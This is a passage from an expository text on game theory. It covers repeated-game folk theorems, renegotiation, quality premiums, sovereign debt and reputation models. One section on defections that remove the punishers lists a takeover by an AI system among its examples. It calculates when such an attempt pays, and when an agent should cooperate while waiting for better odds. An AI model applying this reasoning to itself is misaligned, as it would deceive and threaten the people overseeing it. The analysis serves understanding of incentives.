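A maximizer cooperates, and if the other player defects, he punishes him even though this lowers his own immediate payoff. He needs no commitment or taste for revenge to do so, because punishing is his quickest way back to cooperation.

The punishment works if it lasts from two to six rounds. One round is too short, because a defector would average 1.36. Seven rounds are too long, because going through with them would be worth about −2.16, and a player could get −2 by defecting in every round. In Fudenberg and Maskin's proof, the punishment must likewise be bad enough to deter a deviation but still better than receiving the minmax payoff for ever.

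The example also shows how much the theorems differ in strength.

| Threat after a defection | Is it credible? | Lowest δ that sustains cooperation |
|---|---|---|
| The other player punishes for ever (1950s) | No | 0.625 |
| Both defect for ever (Friedman) | Yes | 0.833 |
| Both punish for three rounds, restarting after any shirking (Fudenberg and Maskin) | Yes | 0.63 |

Below 0.625, no punishment can deter defection, because even a lifetime at the minmax payoff would not outweigh the gain. Mutual punishment works almost down to that limit, using a threat that maximizers would carry out.

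### Three or more players

In a larger group, the players may be unable to hold one another to their minmax payoffs all at once. Fudenberg and Maskin therefore reward the punishers. The other players hold the offender to his minmax payoff for long enough to cancel his gain. For the rest of the game, each punisher averages slightly more than he would have if he had been the offender. A punisher who shirks becomes the next offender and loses this bonus.

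The group must be able to give the bonus to the punishers without also giving it to the offender. Fudenberg and Maskin's full dimensionality condition is meant to ensure this. It requires the set of feasible average payoffs above the minmax payoffs to have as many dimensions as there are players. For three players, the set must be a solid, not a line or a flat sheet.

They give an example in which the condition fails. Three players each choose one of two actions, and all of them get 1 if their choices match and 0 if they don't. Any two players can hold the third to 0 by choosing differently from each other, so every minmax payoff is 0. Yet no subgame-perfect equilibrium gives an average below 1/4. Whatever the three plan to do, even if they choose at random, there is an action that at least two of them each take with probability at least 1/2. The third player can choose the same action and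 get 1 with probability at least 1/4. Since all three always receive the same payoff, any reward for carrying out a punishment rewards the offender just as much. Fudenberg and Maskin call such games degenerate. The condition holds when interests diverge at least a little, as they do in most groups.

### The same reasoning supports exploitation

The folk theorems show that cooperation is possible between patient maximizers, not that it will happen. They also allow permanent defection and many other arrangements that nobody would call cooperation.

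Suppose g = l = 1, and one player cooperates in every round while the other defects in two rounds out of five, chosen by a public draw. The exploited player averages 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × (−1) = 0.2, and the exploiter averages 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 2 = 1.4. If either departs from this pattern, both defect forever. The exploited player would gain 1 immediately by defecting but lose 0.2 in every later round, so he keeps cooperating whenever δ is at least 5/6, and his concern for his record as a cooperator keeps him in a bad bargain.

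The product-choice game has a similarly wide range of equilibria, in which the firm averages anything from 1 to 2 per sale. *Reputation Effects* (Mailath, 2007) reports that a δ of 1/2 is enough for the whole range, even without randomizing. The theorem gives no reason to rule out the low end, where the firm makes low effort forever.

Artificial agents have had the same difficulty. Burkov and Chaib-draa observed in 2013 that most learning algorithms for repeated games settled on stationary behaviour, in which an agent ignores the others' past actions. In the prisoner's dilemma, such an agent always defects, although better equilibria exist.

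Commitment would remove this uncertainty. In the three-action game above, suppose one player publicly binds himself to cooperate until the other fails to, and then to punish forever. The other player would average at most 0.2 × 6 + 0.8 × (−2) = −0.4 if he defected, so he cooperates in every round and averages 1. The first player can count on this result because he is bound to carry out the threat whether or not he would want to. He could also bind himself to harsher terms and take more than an equal share.

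A maximizer who can't bind himself can only propose an equilibrium, such as the two rounds of mutual punishment. If each player expects the other to follow it, both will. But they would also both defect forever if they expected that of each other.

### What if the players forgive each other?

If players can negotiate a good equilibrium at the start, they can presumably negotiate a return to it after a defection. Farrell and Maskin (1989), in *Renegotiation in Repeated Games*, argue that this makes punishments that hurt both sides less credible. Grim trigger doesn't deter a player who expects to be forgiven. Neither does the mutual punishment in the three-action example, which leaves both players with an average of −0.44 when they could get 1 each by ignoring the defection.

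Farrell and Maskin call a subgame-perfect equilibrium weakly renegotiation-proof if it never leads to a situation that is worse for both players than another it could lead to. Grim trigger fails this test, and so does mutual punishment. A penance that benefits the victim can pass. In the ordinary prisoner's dilemma, the offender cooperates for a while as the victim defects, and then both cooperate again. The victim does better during the penance than under mutual cooperation, so he won't agree to skip it.

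A penance also works in the three-action game at δ = 0.8, and it takes only one round. The offender cooperates while the victim punishes him, which gives the offender −7 and the victim 5. If the offender refuses, he must do the penance in the next round. If the victim deviates, he becomes the offender.

1. The offender averages 0.2 × (−7) + 0.8 × 1 = −0.6 if he accepts the penance. If he defects instead, he averages 0.2 × (−2) + 0.8 × (−0.6) = −0.88, so he accepts.
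2. The original defection yields 0.2 × 6 + 0.8 × (−0.6) = 0.72, which is less than the 1 from cooperating.
3. The victim averages 0.2 × 5 + 0.8 × 1 = 1.8 by carrying out the punishment, so he prefers it to forgiving.

Farrell and Maskin prove that in the prisoner's dilemma, sufficiently patient players can attain every pair of average payoffs above the minmax payoffs, even if they can renegotiate. In other games, renegotiation rules out some of these outcomes. Without it, two firms with no production costs could share the largest possible joint profit in any way that gave each a positive share. When they can renegotiate, each needs more than a ninth of that profit if they compete by choosing quantities, and almost a third if they compete by setting prices.

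In some games no cooperation survives. Farrell and Maskin describe a version of stone-scissors-paper in which the winner gets 1 and the loser gets 0, or both get 0 if they tie. Any choice of actions that limits one player to a low payoff gives the other player no more than that, so the punisher never gains by punishing. Each player gets 1/3 on average, as in a single round, although they could average 1/2 by taking turns to win.

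How seriously to take this depends on whether the original plan keeps any force after the players renegotiate. Farrell and Maskin assume that it keeps none. In work they discuss, de Marzo assumes instead that a social norm supports the original plan and that any player can insist on returning to it. For a class of two-player games, he recovers every pair of average payoffs above the minmax levels. His assumption seems plausible for people who share strong norms. But two maximizers dealing in private have no obvious reason to carry out a punishment that hurts them both, whereas a player who had bound himself to carry it out would have no choice.

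### Partners who come only once

A long-lived player often deals with a succession of partners who each play one round and leave. Fudenberg, Kreps and Maskin (1990) worked out the folk theorem for this case in *Repeated Games with Long-run and Short-run Players*. The partners know the long-lived player's record, but because each plays only once, each always makes the best reply for that round.

In the ordinary prisoner's dilemma, this rules out cooperation. Defection is the best reply to everything, so every partner defects, and the long-lived player does too, however patient he is. Cooperation becomes possible if the partner moves first in each round. The long-lived player then defects immediately against a partner who defects, and cooperates with one who cooperates because he wants future partners to trust him.

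Customers in the product-choice game are partners of this kind. They can still reward a good record, because the custom product is their best reply when they expect high effort. But the firm's average payoff can't exceed 2, however patient it is. Fudenberg and colleagues' reasoning about a similar game shows why.

1. Let V be the highest average the firm can get in any equilibrium. A customer buys the custom product only if she thinks high effort is at least as likely as low effort.
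2. High effort must then be something the firm is willing to choose in that round. If it does, it gets at most 2 now and averages at most V afterwards.
3. So V ≤ (1−δ) × 2 + δV, which gives **V ≤ 2**. A round in which the customer buys the standard product can't raise this limit, because the firm then gets at most 1.

The limit exists because customers see the firm's effort but not how it chose that effort. If the firm could commit to making high effort in a random selection of just over half its sales, it would average close to 2.5. Without that commitment, it will randomize honestly only if later losses cancel the extra 1 it earns from each low-effort sale. Those losses bring its average back to 2 or less. If customers could inspect the firm's randomizing device after each sale, they could punish the firm for cheating on the odds instead of for making low effort. A sufficiently patient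 firm could then average anything above 1, up to 2.5.

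## One large defection against the value of future reputation

The folk theorems concern how patient players must be when the payoffs of a game are fixed. But a person's patience may stay much the same while the temptations he meets vary greatly in size. How large a gain from cheating can the fear of losing a reputation outweigh at a given discount factor?

Suppose a player gets 1 from each round of cooperation, his discount factor, δ, is 0.95, and he will get nothing once others learn that he has cheated. Future cooperation is worth δ/(1−δ), or 19, to him today, so he cheats only if the gain from cheating, g, is above 19. If others find out only with probability q, and otherwise deal with him as before, his expected loss from cheating is 19q, so at q = 1/2 he cheats if g is above 9.5.

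Greater patience raises this limit, to 99 at δ = 0.99, but the limit stays finite for any δ below 1. A long clean record doesn't raise it.

### When the stakes vary

If each round carries a 1 per cent chance of a temptation above the player's limit, the chance that none arrives in 100 rounds is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent. He therefore has about a 63 per cent chance of betraying his partner within 100 rounds. He will probably look reliable for a while first, since the chance that he betrays his partner in the first 20 rounds is only about 18 per cent.

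The prospect of betrayal also changes his partner's behaviour beforehand. If a betrayal would cost her 50 and end the relationship, and she can't foresee it, she expects 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 50 = 0.49 from each round they reach. Her future with him is then worth about 7.8 instead of 19, so a gain of 10, which she would otherwise have refused, is now enough to make her cheat.

If both players know in advance that round 50 will bring the large temptation, that round acts as a last round. The tempted player won't cooperate in it, and if the relationship ends there, neither player has future cooperation to protect in round 49. Trust can then unravel back to the first round by backward induction. The players can prevent this if they can skip round 50 or lower its stakes, then resume in round 51.

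*A Supergame-Theoretic Model of Business Cycles and Price Wars During Booms* (Rotemberg and Saloner, 1984) studies a cartel whose firms keep prices high without an enforceable agreement. Each firm sees the current level of demand and then sets its price. It can take all the other firms' customers for one period by slightly undercutting them, but every firm then sells at cost forever. A boom increases the gain from undercutting but not the loss from the punishment, because the model treats demand in each period as independent of demand in the last. In a big enough boom, undercutting would be worthwhile at the monopoly price, so the firms lower the price until undercutting is no longer worthwhile, and the cartel survives.

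For example, suppose two firms have δ = 0.95. At the monopoly price, each would earn 1 in an ordinary period and 40 in a boom, which has a 1 per cent chance of occurring in any period.

1. Let K be what future collusion is worth to each firm. Undercutting in a boom gains a firm the other's profit, so the most each can earn without tempting the other is K.
2. Profit per period then averages 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × K, and K is 19 times this average, so K = 18.81 + 0.19K.
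3. This gives **K ≈ 23.2**. In a boom the firms cut the price until each earns 23.2 instead of 40.

If the firms could only charge the monopoly price or compete outright, they would earn nothing in booms, and K would be 18.8. More firms make collusion harder, because a firm that cheats gains the profits of all the others. The arrangement also depends on every firm seeing the boom before it sets its price. If only one firm knows about a huge order, the others can't reduce the gain from cheating in time.

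Rotemberg and Saloner offer some evidence that cartels behave this way. Between 1947 and 1981, the real price of cement in the United States tended to fall when the economy grew faster. In the car industry, competitive pricing fits the boom year of 1955 better than collusion does, while collusion fits 1954 and 1956. The railway cartel between Chicago and New York had its worst price wars of the early 1880s in 1881, 1884 and 1885, the years when it carried the most grain. Low rates would have attracted freight on their own, but ice also tended to close the competing lake route for longer in those years.

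The wider evidence is weaker. *Business Cycles and Oligopoly Supergames*, a study of American manufacturing, reports little support for price wars in either booms or recessions. High-margin industries did, however, show a more countercyclical pattern, as the model predicts. The theory is also less clear when firms choose quantities instead of prices, because higher demand then doesn't always make cheating more tempting.

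### Paying for honesty

The cartel lowers the temptation to cheat, but customers who want honest suppliers can instead raise the value of the future business that a cheating supplier would lose. Klein and Leffler (1981) point out in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance* that this business is worth nothing in a perfectly competitive market. Competition drives the price down to cost, so an honest firm earns no profit from its next sale and loses nothing when its customers leave. If customers can't judge quality before they buy, the firm will sell them poor goods at the price of good ones, even if every customer hears of it immediately and none returns. Customers foresee this and pay only for the lowest quality.

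Good quality therefore requires a price that stays above cost. Shapiro (1980) calculates the necessary premium in *Premiums for High Quality Products as Rents to Reputation*. Suppose a good product costs 10 to make, the worst version a firm can sell costs 6, and the interest rate is 5 per cent per period.

1. A firm that cheats once at price p and then leaves the market earns p − 6.
2. A firm that stays honest earns p − 10 now and in every later period, which is worth 21(p − 10) in total.
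3. Honesty is at least as good if 21(p − 10) ≥ p − 6, which gives **p ≥ 10.20**.

In general, the premium is the interest rate per period times the difference in cost between the good product and the worst one. It is only 0.20 here because customers catch the cheat after one period and come back often. If a period lasts ten years, interest per period is about 63 per cent and the premium rises to about 2.50. If customers notice poor quality only half the time, the premium doubles to 0.40, for the same reason that a 50 per cent chance of exposure halved the limit from 19 to 9.5. A legal minimum standard can reduce the premium by reducing what cheating saves. If the worst legal product costs 8 to make, the premium falls to 0.10, but people who wanted the cheapest product can no longer buy it.

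The premium does not make it profitable to enter the market. A newcomer has no reputation, so customers will pay it only 6 for a product that costs 10 to make. It loses 4 on its first sale and then earns 0.20 a period for ever, which is worth exactly 4 at 5 per cent interest. If newcomers could charge more than 6 from the start, firms would enter, sell low-quality products for one period and disappear.

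In Klein and Leffler's version, established firms spend the premium on things they can't resell, such as an expensive sign, a carpet cut to fit one shop, or advertising. A firm that cheats loses what it spent on them, so the spending works like collateral. It also lets customers who don't know the firm's costs see that it has a lot to lose. Firms don't compete the premium away by cutting prices, because customers would take a lower price as a sign that the firm means to cheat.

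The premium needed to keep a firm honest depends partly on how much the firm can sell while cheating. Klein and Leffler calculate that, at a real interest rate of 5 per cent, some premium will be enough as long as cheating wouldn't let the firm expand its output by more than 20 times what it would sell honestly. A factory can easily meet this condition, but a seller who can take a very large number of orders before delivering anything, as in an exit scam, may not. Even where an adequate premium exists, customers may not think good quality is worth paying it for, and may prefer to buy more of the cheap product, which is easier to do with most goods than with medicines.

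### When the cheat can manage alone

All these calculations assume that a cheat gets nothing after exposure. If he could still get b per round elsewhere, he would lose only 1 − b per round, and the limit at δ = 0.95 would be 19(1 − b). At b = 1, he would lose nothing by cheating, so any temptation would be enough to make him cheat.

The best-known argument of this kind concerns loans to governments. Creditors can seldom seize much from a foreign state that refuses to pay. According to *Sovereign Debt as a Contingent Claim*, by Grossman and Van Huyck, governments still repay because they would gain less from repudiating a debt than they would lose in the long run if lenders stopped trusting them. Lenders excuse some defaults if both sides understood in advance that the circumstances behind them might arise. Bulow and Rogoff (1988), in *Sovereign Debt*, argue that reputation can't make a small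 country repay if the only penalty for default is the loss of future loans and the country can still save abroad.

In the simplest version of their argument, a country's debt never rises above 100 and carries 5 per cent interest. The debt must have some ceiling because lenders won't advance more than the country's future output could repay. When the debt reaches 100, the country stops paying and opens a savings account abroad. Each year it deposits 5 less than it would have paid its lenders. In a year when it would have borrowed, it instead withdraws the amount of the loan plus 5.

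| Year | If it honours the debt | Debt afterwards | If it defaults | Savings afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 100 | – | 0 |
| 1 | pays 25 | 80 | deposits 20 | 20 |
| 2 | borrows 10 | 94 | withdraws 15 | 6 |
| 3 | pays 15 | 83.7 | deposits 10 | 16.3 |

The savings always equal 100 minus the debt that the country would have had. Since that debt would never have exceeded 100, the savings never run out. The country gets through bad years as well as it did by borrowing, and has 5 more to spend every year. Lenders can foresee this, so they never make the loan.

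Bulow and Rogoff's proof is more general. The ceiling can move with the market value of the country's future output, and the defaulter can buy insurance by paying in advance. This insurance replaces loans whose repayment depended on harvests or commodity prices. They conclude that lending to small countries depends on direct sanctions, such as seizing a country's foreign assets or obstructing its trade. In a second theorem, they show that a country can borrow no more than the value of these sanctions, and that a good reputation for repaying does not raise this limit.

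The conclusion depends on assumptions that may not hold. Bulow and Rogoff accept that a default could damage a country's other relationships, for instance by setting off a trade war, but then the harm from the trade war determines how much the country can borrow. Insurance that matches the country's particular risks might also be unavailable, though they doubt that its absence would support much debt.

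A more basic objection is that a savings account is also a promise. Bulow and Rogoff assume that courts in the investors' countries will make the bank return the money, so the bank can commit even though the country can't. Kletzer and Wright's *Sovereign Debt as Intertemporal Barter* assumes no outside enforcement. In their model, the gains from continuing to deal with one another are enough to keep everyone cooperating, including rival lenders who might otherwise do business with a defaulter. A country's reputation may therefore support lending if its other possible partners depend on reputation too.

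### Defections that leave nobody to punish

The Foole's strongest example was the heir who kills his father for the throne. Once he is king, the people who would have punished him can no longer do so. A military coup has the same structure, as would a takeover by an AI system. For a defection like this, the chance that it will fail matters more than the chance that others will find out.

At δ = 0.95, cooperation from the present round on is worth 1 + 19 = 20. Suppose that an attempt at a large defection is worth 1,000 if it succeeds and leaves the player with nothing if it fails. If it succeeds with probability p, the attempt is worth 1,000p, which exceeds 20 when p is above 2 per cent. This assumes that the player is risk-neutral, that failure leaves him exactly nothing, and that δ affects only the value of cooperating.

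| Case | Chance of success above which the attempt pays |
|---|---|
| Original assumptions | 2% |
| Payoffs are money, and utility is its square root | 14% |
| Failure costs him 100 | 11% |
| Failure costs him 1,000 | 51% |
| Failure leaves him 10 | 1% |
| δ = 0.99, success still worth 1,000 | 10% |
| δ = 0.99, success worth 50 in every round | 2% |

Risk neutrality is an assumption about how payoffs relate to utility. If 20 and 1,000 are utilities, they include any dislike of risk, and a maximizer compares the expected values. If they are sums of money, and each extra unit of money matters less than the one before, the prize is worth much less than fifty times the cooperative future. A player who already has nearly everything he wants may need to be almost certain of success before defecting.

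If a failed attempt leaves him with f, the threshold is (20 − f)/(1,000 − f). The threshold rises with the severity of the punishment for failure, and can rise a great deal. If failure left him no worse off than cooperation, he would try at any chance of success.

In the last two rows, the effect of greater patience depends on whether the prize is a fixed sum or comes in every round. Patience makes cooperation worth more, so it deters the attempt if the prize is fixed. But power usually benefits its holder over time. A prize of 50 in every round is also worth 1,000 at δ = 0.95, and greater patience raises its value in the same proportion as the value of cooperation, so the threshold stays at 2 per cent however patient the player becomes. In the folk theorems, by contrast, patience makes cooperation easier to sustain.

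Even if his chance is above 2 per cent, he may not try immediately. Suppose he has a 5 per cent chance now but expects a 50 per cent chance in 20 rounds' time. Trying now is worth 50, while cooperating for 20 rounds and then trying is worth about 192. He therefore waits, and for those 20 rounds he behaves the same as someone who will never try.

### Smaller steps, bonds and better prospects

Players can guard against a large temptation to defect by starting with a small one. *Starting Small in an Unfamiliar Environment* (Rauch and Watson, 1999) describes firms that give an unfamiliar supplier in a developing country a trial order to find out whether it can handle a large project. Growing stakes also give the future more weight. If they rise by 30 per cent each round, the weight on the next round is 1.3δ instead of δ. With g = 1 and δ = 0.4, that weight is 0.52, just above the threshold of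 one half. Once the stakes stop growing, it falls back to 0.4 and the players defect. If both know when that will happen, the prospect of future cooperation no longer deters defection in the earlier rounds either.

Starting small is more useful when people aren't sure what kind of partner they have. In *Starting Small and Commitment*, Watson models long partnerships in which each side is uncertain about the other. The stakes grow over time, good and bad partners separate quickly, and two good partners can come to cooperate no matter how pessimistic they were at first.

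Andreoni, Kuhn and Samuelson (2016), in *Starting Small*, tested a much shorter version. Pairs of subjects played two prisoner's dilemmas in a row, with a fixed total stake split between the two games. The pairs earned most when roughly a third to two-fifths of the stakes were in the first game. Subjects who could propose the division moved towards this range, and the same division produced higher earnings when players had chosen it than when a computer had imposed it.

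The first step mustn't be too small, though. As Andreoni and colleagues explain, if almost all the stakes are in the second game, a would-be cheat gives up very little by cooperating in the first, and his partner learns very little from it. Similarly, a supplier's perfect record on small orders is weak evidence that he will honor an enormous one.

People can also split a large exchange into parts. If cheating on the whole exchange would gain 30, it exceeds a limit of 19, but cheating on either half would gain only 15, provided that neither side starts the second half before the first is complete. A grant abstract on Grantome gives the example of arms reductions, which countries usually agree to in phases because a huge agreement would be disastrous for the side that complied if the other cheated. But if the parties have no further dealings after the last part, nothing deters cheating on that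 part.

When the exchange can't be split, a bond can make up the difference. If a cheat also forfeits a bond of B when others find out, his limit becomes q(19 + B). To deter a gain of 30, the bond must be 11 if exposure is certain and 41 if its probability is one half. Klein and Leffler describe franchise companies that own the land under a franchisee's business, so that a franchisee who cuts corners can lose the fixtures he has paid for. But the company might also terminate an honest franchisee to take the fixtures, so whoever holds a bond needs a reason not to steal it.

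The remaining option is to make the relationship more valuable. Klein (1995), in *The economics of franchise contracts*, argues that franchise contracts keep franchisees in line by giving them a stream of premium income that they would lose if they cheated. Raising the payoff from cooperation from 1 to 2 per round doubles the limit to 38, but somebody has to pay for the increase in every round, including the many with no serious temptation to defect.

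These remedies do much less against a player who could remove his punishers. A prize such as a throne can't be split into instalments. He forfeits a bond only if he fails, since he can take it back if he succeeds, so a bond of 100 raises the chance of success at which defection pays only from 2 to about 11 per cent. Better prospects from cooperation can deter him, but they have to improve as his chance of success rises. If failure would leave him nothing, cooperation has to be worth at least p times as much to him as success, where p is his chance of success. For a prize worth 50 per round, that means 5 per round at a 10 per cent chance and 25 at an even chance.

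## Games with a known last round

A known last round can undo cooperation, just as a large temptation can when both players see it coming. Suppose two maximizers will play the prisoner's dilemma exactly 100 times and both know it. They can solve the game by backward induction, working from the last round to the first.

1. In round 100 there is no future to protect, so both defect whatever has happened before.
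2. In round 99, both know that they will defect in round 100 anyway. Cooperating now can't earn either of them anything later, so both defect.
3. The same reasoning applies to round 98, and so on back to round 1.

Patience can't sustain cooperation when the last round is known. At δ = 0.95, an open-ended game lasts 20 rounds on average, and players can sustain cooperation when the gain from cheating is as high as 19, but if the game lasts exactly 20 rounds, even a tiny gain rules cooperation out. Empty threats can't sustain it either, because even the Nash equilibria contain no cooperation. In the last round in which anyone was due to cooperate, that player could defect without losing anything later, since he was going to get 0 in every later round anyway.

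### The chain-store paradox

Threats unravel in the same way. In a game devised by the economist Reinhard Selten, a chain store has branches in twenty towns, and in each town one local firm may open a rival shop. The firms decide in turn, and each sees what happened in the earlier towns. If a firm enters, the chain can accommodate it by sharing the market or fight it with ruinous prices.

| In each town | Local firm gets | Chain gets |
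|---|---|---|
| Firm stays out | 1 | 5 |
| Firm enters, chain accommodates | 2 | 2 |
| Firm enters, chain fights | 0 | 0 |

In the twentieth town, the chain has no later entrants to deter, so it accommodates, and the firm enters. Fighting in the nineteenth town can't keep the twentieth firm out, so the chain accommodates there too. By backward induction, all twenty firms enter, and the chain earns 40.

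The chain would do much better if firms believed its threats. If it scared off the first seventeen firms and accommodated the last three, it would earn 91. Even if ten of the seventeen entered and it fought them all, it would earn 41. If it could publicly bind itself to fight every entrant, no firm would enter and it would earn 100.

In *The Chain Store Paradox*, Selten (1974) calls this a "disturbing disagreement between plausible game behavior and game theoretical reasoning". He could find no mistake in the induction, yet he thought sensible players would not follow it. His explanation was that human rationality is limited. People may decide by routine or by imagining how events will unfold, and even someone who has worked out the solution may not act on it.

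The induction also requires the firms to ignore the chain's past behavior. As Milgrom and Roberts (1982) point out in *Predation, Reputation, and Entry Deterrence*, a firm that has watched the chain fight every earlier rival must still be certain that the chain will accommodate it, even though the same theory had made it certain that none of those fights would happen.

Rosenthal (1981) questioned this certainty in *Games of Perfect Information, Predatory Pricing and the Chain-Store Paradox*. He thought players should put probabilities on one another's later moves, as they would with any other uncertain event, because people make mistakes or reason differently. Even a slight doubt that the chain will accommodate it lowers the last firm's expected gain from entering. Rosenthal expected such doubts to grow as the players reasoned backwards, until most firms stayed out. But the chain gains from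 a fight in town 19 only if the fight makes the last firm expect another one, and he doesn't explain why it would.

### Ways to avoid the unravelling

The simplest way to block the backward induction is to make the end uncertain. If there is always a good enough chance of another round, the induction has no last round to start from. This doesn't work if everyone knows the latest round in which the game could end. If a game may stop at any time but can't go beyond round 100, players who reach round 100 know it is the last, and cooperation unravels backward from there.

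Players can also know the length almost exactly without it being common knowledge. Suppose a computer draws the length at random, with no upper limit and each length 0.9 times as likely as the length one round shorter. It tells each player two consecutive numbers, one of which is the true length. Ann's lower number is always odd and Bob's is always even, so in a game of 100 rounds Ann hears "99 or 100" and Bob hears "100 or 101". Each plans to cooperate until the round with the higher number, then defect in that round. If the other defects first, they plan to defect in every round after that.

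With g = l = 0.5, this plan is an equilibrium. Cooperation is hardest to sustain when Ann reaches round 99. If it is the last round, Bob has heard "98 or 99" and will defect, so she loses 0.5 by cooperating. If there is another round, she gets 1 now by cooperating and 1.5 in round 100 by defecting. There is a 47 per cent chance of another round, so cooperating is worth 0.92 on average and defecting 0.71. The players therefore cooperate in every round but the last, when one of them defects on the other. The induction fails because no upper limit on the game's length is common knowledge. Ann knows that the game can't go past 100, but Bob thinks she may have heard "101 or 102", in which case she would think he may have heard "102 or 103", and so on.

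Abraham Neyman proves a much stronger result in *Cooperation in the Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma*. In his version, the players always know the game's length to within one round and almost always know it exactly, and the length hardly varies. This small departure from common knowledge lets Nash equilibrium payoffs come close to any feasible payoffs above the minmax levels. The result also holds for other stage games.

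Cooperation can survive a known last round in a third way if the stage game has more than one equilibrium. Fudenberg and Maskin mention work by Benoit and Krishna showing that results like the folk theorem can then hold even in a finite game. For example, suppose the prisoner's dilemma with g = l = 0.5 has a third action, trade, which gives each player 0.8 if both choose it and −1 if only one does. Mutual trade and mutual defection are then both equilibria of a single round. In a two-round game, the players can agree to cooperate first and then trade, but to defect in the second round if anyone defects in the first. A player gets 1.8 in total by keeping the agreement and 1.5 by defecting in the first round. The punishment is credible for the same reason as Friedman's. But it hurts both players, so they may agree to trade anyway, and Farrell and Maskin's objection applies here too.

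The ordinary prisoner's dilemma has only one equilibrium, so players can't reward earlier cooperation by choosing a better equilibrium in the last round. Cooperation could still survive if the players were not quite maximizers. Against grim trigger in a 100-round game with g = 0.5, the best strategy is to cooperate 99 times and then defect, for a total of 100.5. A player who always cooperates gets 100, and if he doesn't care about a difference of half a per cent, he may as well do so. A maximizer does care, and the difference is no longer small once round 100 arrives, because the choice is then between 1 and 1.5.

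Limited complexity can have the same effect. Suppose each player is a simple machine with a fixed number of internal states, which determine its next move. To cooperate for 99 rounds and then defect, a machine facing a steady cooperator needs 100 states. With fewer, it must return to an earlier state before round 100, and it then keeps repeating the same cycle of cooperation. A machine with 99 states could defect in round 99, but against grim trigger it would earn 99.5, less than the 100 from cooperating. So two machines that play grim trigger are in equilibrium if neither can have more than 99 states. This result depends on the players being unable to count to 100, which most people and computers can do easily.

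### What if one player might be tit-for-tat?

The solution that led to the modern theory of reputation keeps the players rational and the last round fixed, but makes one player slightly unsure about the other. In *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely-Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma*, Kreps, Milgrom and colleagues (1982) suppose that Ann is a maximizer and thinks Bob is one too, except for a small chance μ that he can only play tit-for-tat, the strategy of cooperating first and then copying the other player's previous move. Neither discounts the future. They prove that a maximizing Bob will imitate tit-for-tat for most of a long game.

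The analysis uses sequential equilibrium, which extends subgame perfection to players who are unsure about each other. At every point, a player's strategy for the rest of the game must be optimal given their beliefs, and players must update those beliefs by Bayes' rule whenever it applies. In the steps below, a = 1+g, b = −l, n is the number of rounds left, including the current one, and q is the probability Ann currently assigns to tit-for-tat.

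1. If it becomes common knowledge that Bob is a maximizer, both players defect from then on and get 0. This is ordinary backward induction.
2. If Ann has just defected, a maximizing Bob defects too. Tit-for-tat would copy her, so by cooperating he would give himself away and get nothing later. Defecting earns him more now and can't leave him with less than 0 afterwards.
3. If Ann has just cooperated, she can expect at least **qn + b** from the rest of the game. She could cooperate until Bob defects and then defect forever. This earns her n if he is tit-for-tat, and b at worst if he isn't.
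4. If Ann has just defected, she can expect at least **q(n−1) + 2b**. She can get back to the position in step 3 by cooperating for one round while Bob defects.
5. A maximizing Bob can expect at least **q(n−1) + 3b − a**. If he imitates tit-for-tat, Ann does at least as well as steps 3 and 4 promise her, and his total is never more than a − b below hers.
6. Suppose Ann has just cooperated. If Bob defects, he gets at most a now and then 0. If he cooperates, he gets at least b now and at least q(n−2) + 3b − a afterwards. He therefore cooperates whenever **n > (2a − 4b + 2q)/q**.

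While the last condition holds, both types of Bob behave identically, so Ann learns nothing about which type he is and q stays at μ. A maximizing Bob is therefore certain to imitate tit-for-tat while more than (2a − 4b + 2μ)/μ rounds remain. With g = l = 0.5 and μ = 0.1, a is 1.5, b is −0.5, and the threshold is 5.2/0.1 = 52 rounds.

Ann might still defect early, but if she defects once and then returns to cooperation, she gets 1.5 and −0.5, a total of 1 over two rounds instead of 2. She won't do this often, because she could get 1 in every round until 52 remain by cooperating. By Kreps and colleagues' argument, she defects early at most 57 times. Bob copies each of these defections, so at most 2 × 57 + 52 = 166 rounds can contain a defection, however long the game is. Some equilibria have no early defections, and both players do better without them. If the players reach an equilibrium that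 no other improves on, nobody defects while more than 53 rounds remain. In a game of 1,000 rounds, they cooperate for at least the first 947.

The limit rises quickly as Ann's doubt shrinks, to 502 rounds at μ = 0.01 and 5,002 at μ = 0.001. These are upper bounds, and Kreps and colleagues acknowledge that they are loose. If Ann were certain that Bob was tit-for-tat, with g = 0.5 and l = 1, the bound would allow defection in the last ten rounds, but she would defect only in the last one.

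Bob can sustain cooperation without fooling Ann. Suppose she knows he is a maximizer, but he isn't sure that she knows. He imitates tit-for-tat in the hope of deceiving her, and she pretends to be deceived because she gains from his cooperation. The same can happen if he knows that she knows, but she isn't sure of that. Only common knowledge that he is a maximizer restores the original induction. So Bob doesn't need the power to bind himself, but some doubt must remain about what he is or what others know.

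### What if the chain might enjoy a fight?

*Reputation and Imperfect Information* (Kreps and Wilson 1982) does the same for threats. The chain is either weak, with the payoffs Selten gave it, or tough, meaning it prefers fighting to accommodating. The local firms initially think it is tough with some small probability p.

A firm's payoffs can be written as 0 if it stays out, w if it enters and the chain accommodates, and w − 1 if it enters and the chain fights. Selten's payoffs correspond to w = 1/2. If the chance of a fight is F, a firm that enters expects (1−F)w + F(w−1) = w − F, so it enters only if F is below w. We can then find the threshold by working backwards.

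1. In the last town, only a tough chain fights. The chance of a fight is p, so the firm stays out if p is above w.
2. With two towns left, a weak chain has a reason to fight if doing so might keep the last firm out. If p is below w, it can't always fight, because a fight would then teach the last firm nothing and that firm would enter anyway. It fights just often enough to raise the last firm's belief to w if it does. By Bayes' rule, the overall chance of a fight is then p/w, so the firm now deciding stays out if p/w is above w, or p is above w².
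3. In general, with n towns left, the firm stays out if **p > wⁿ** and enters if **p < wⁿ**. If p equals wⁿ, the firm doesn't mind which it does, and it chooses at random.

Suppose that the firms give a 1 per cent chance to a tough chain in Selten's game.

| Firm | Towns left | Threshold | Chance of a fight if it enters | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 20 | 0.0001% | 100% | Stays out |
| 13th | 8 | 0.39% | 100% | Stays out |
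| 14th | 7 | 0.78% | 64% | Stays out |
| 15th | 6 | 1.56% | 32% | Enters |

The first fourteen firms stay out, although the chain is 99 per cent likely to be weak and has never fought. The fifteenth enters, and a weak chain has about a 31 per cent chance of fighting it. If the chain accommodates, everyone knows it is weak, and the remaining firms enter. If it fights, the sixteenth firm thinks the chain has about a 3 per cent chance of being tough, and chooses at random whether to enter. Each further fight doubles the chance that the chain is tough, so if it fights in every town from the fifteenth to the nineteenth, the last firm thinks it is as likely to be tough as weak.

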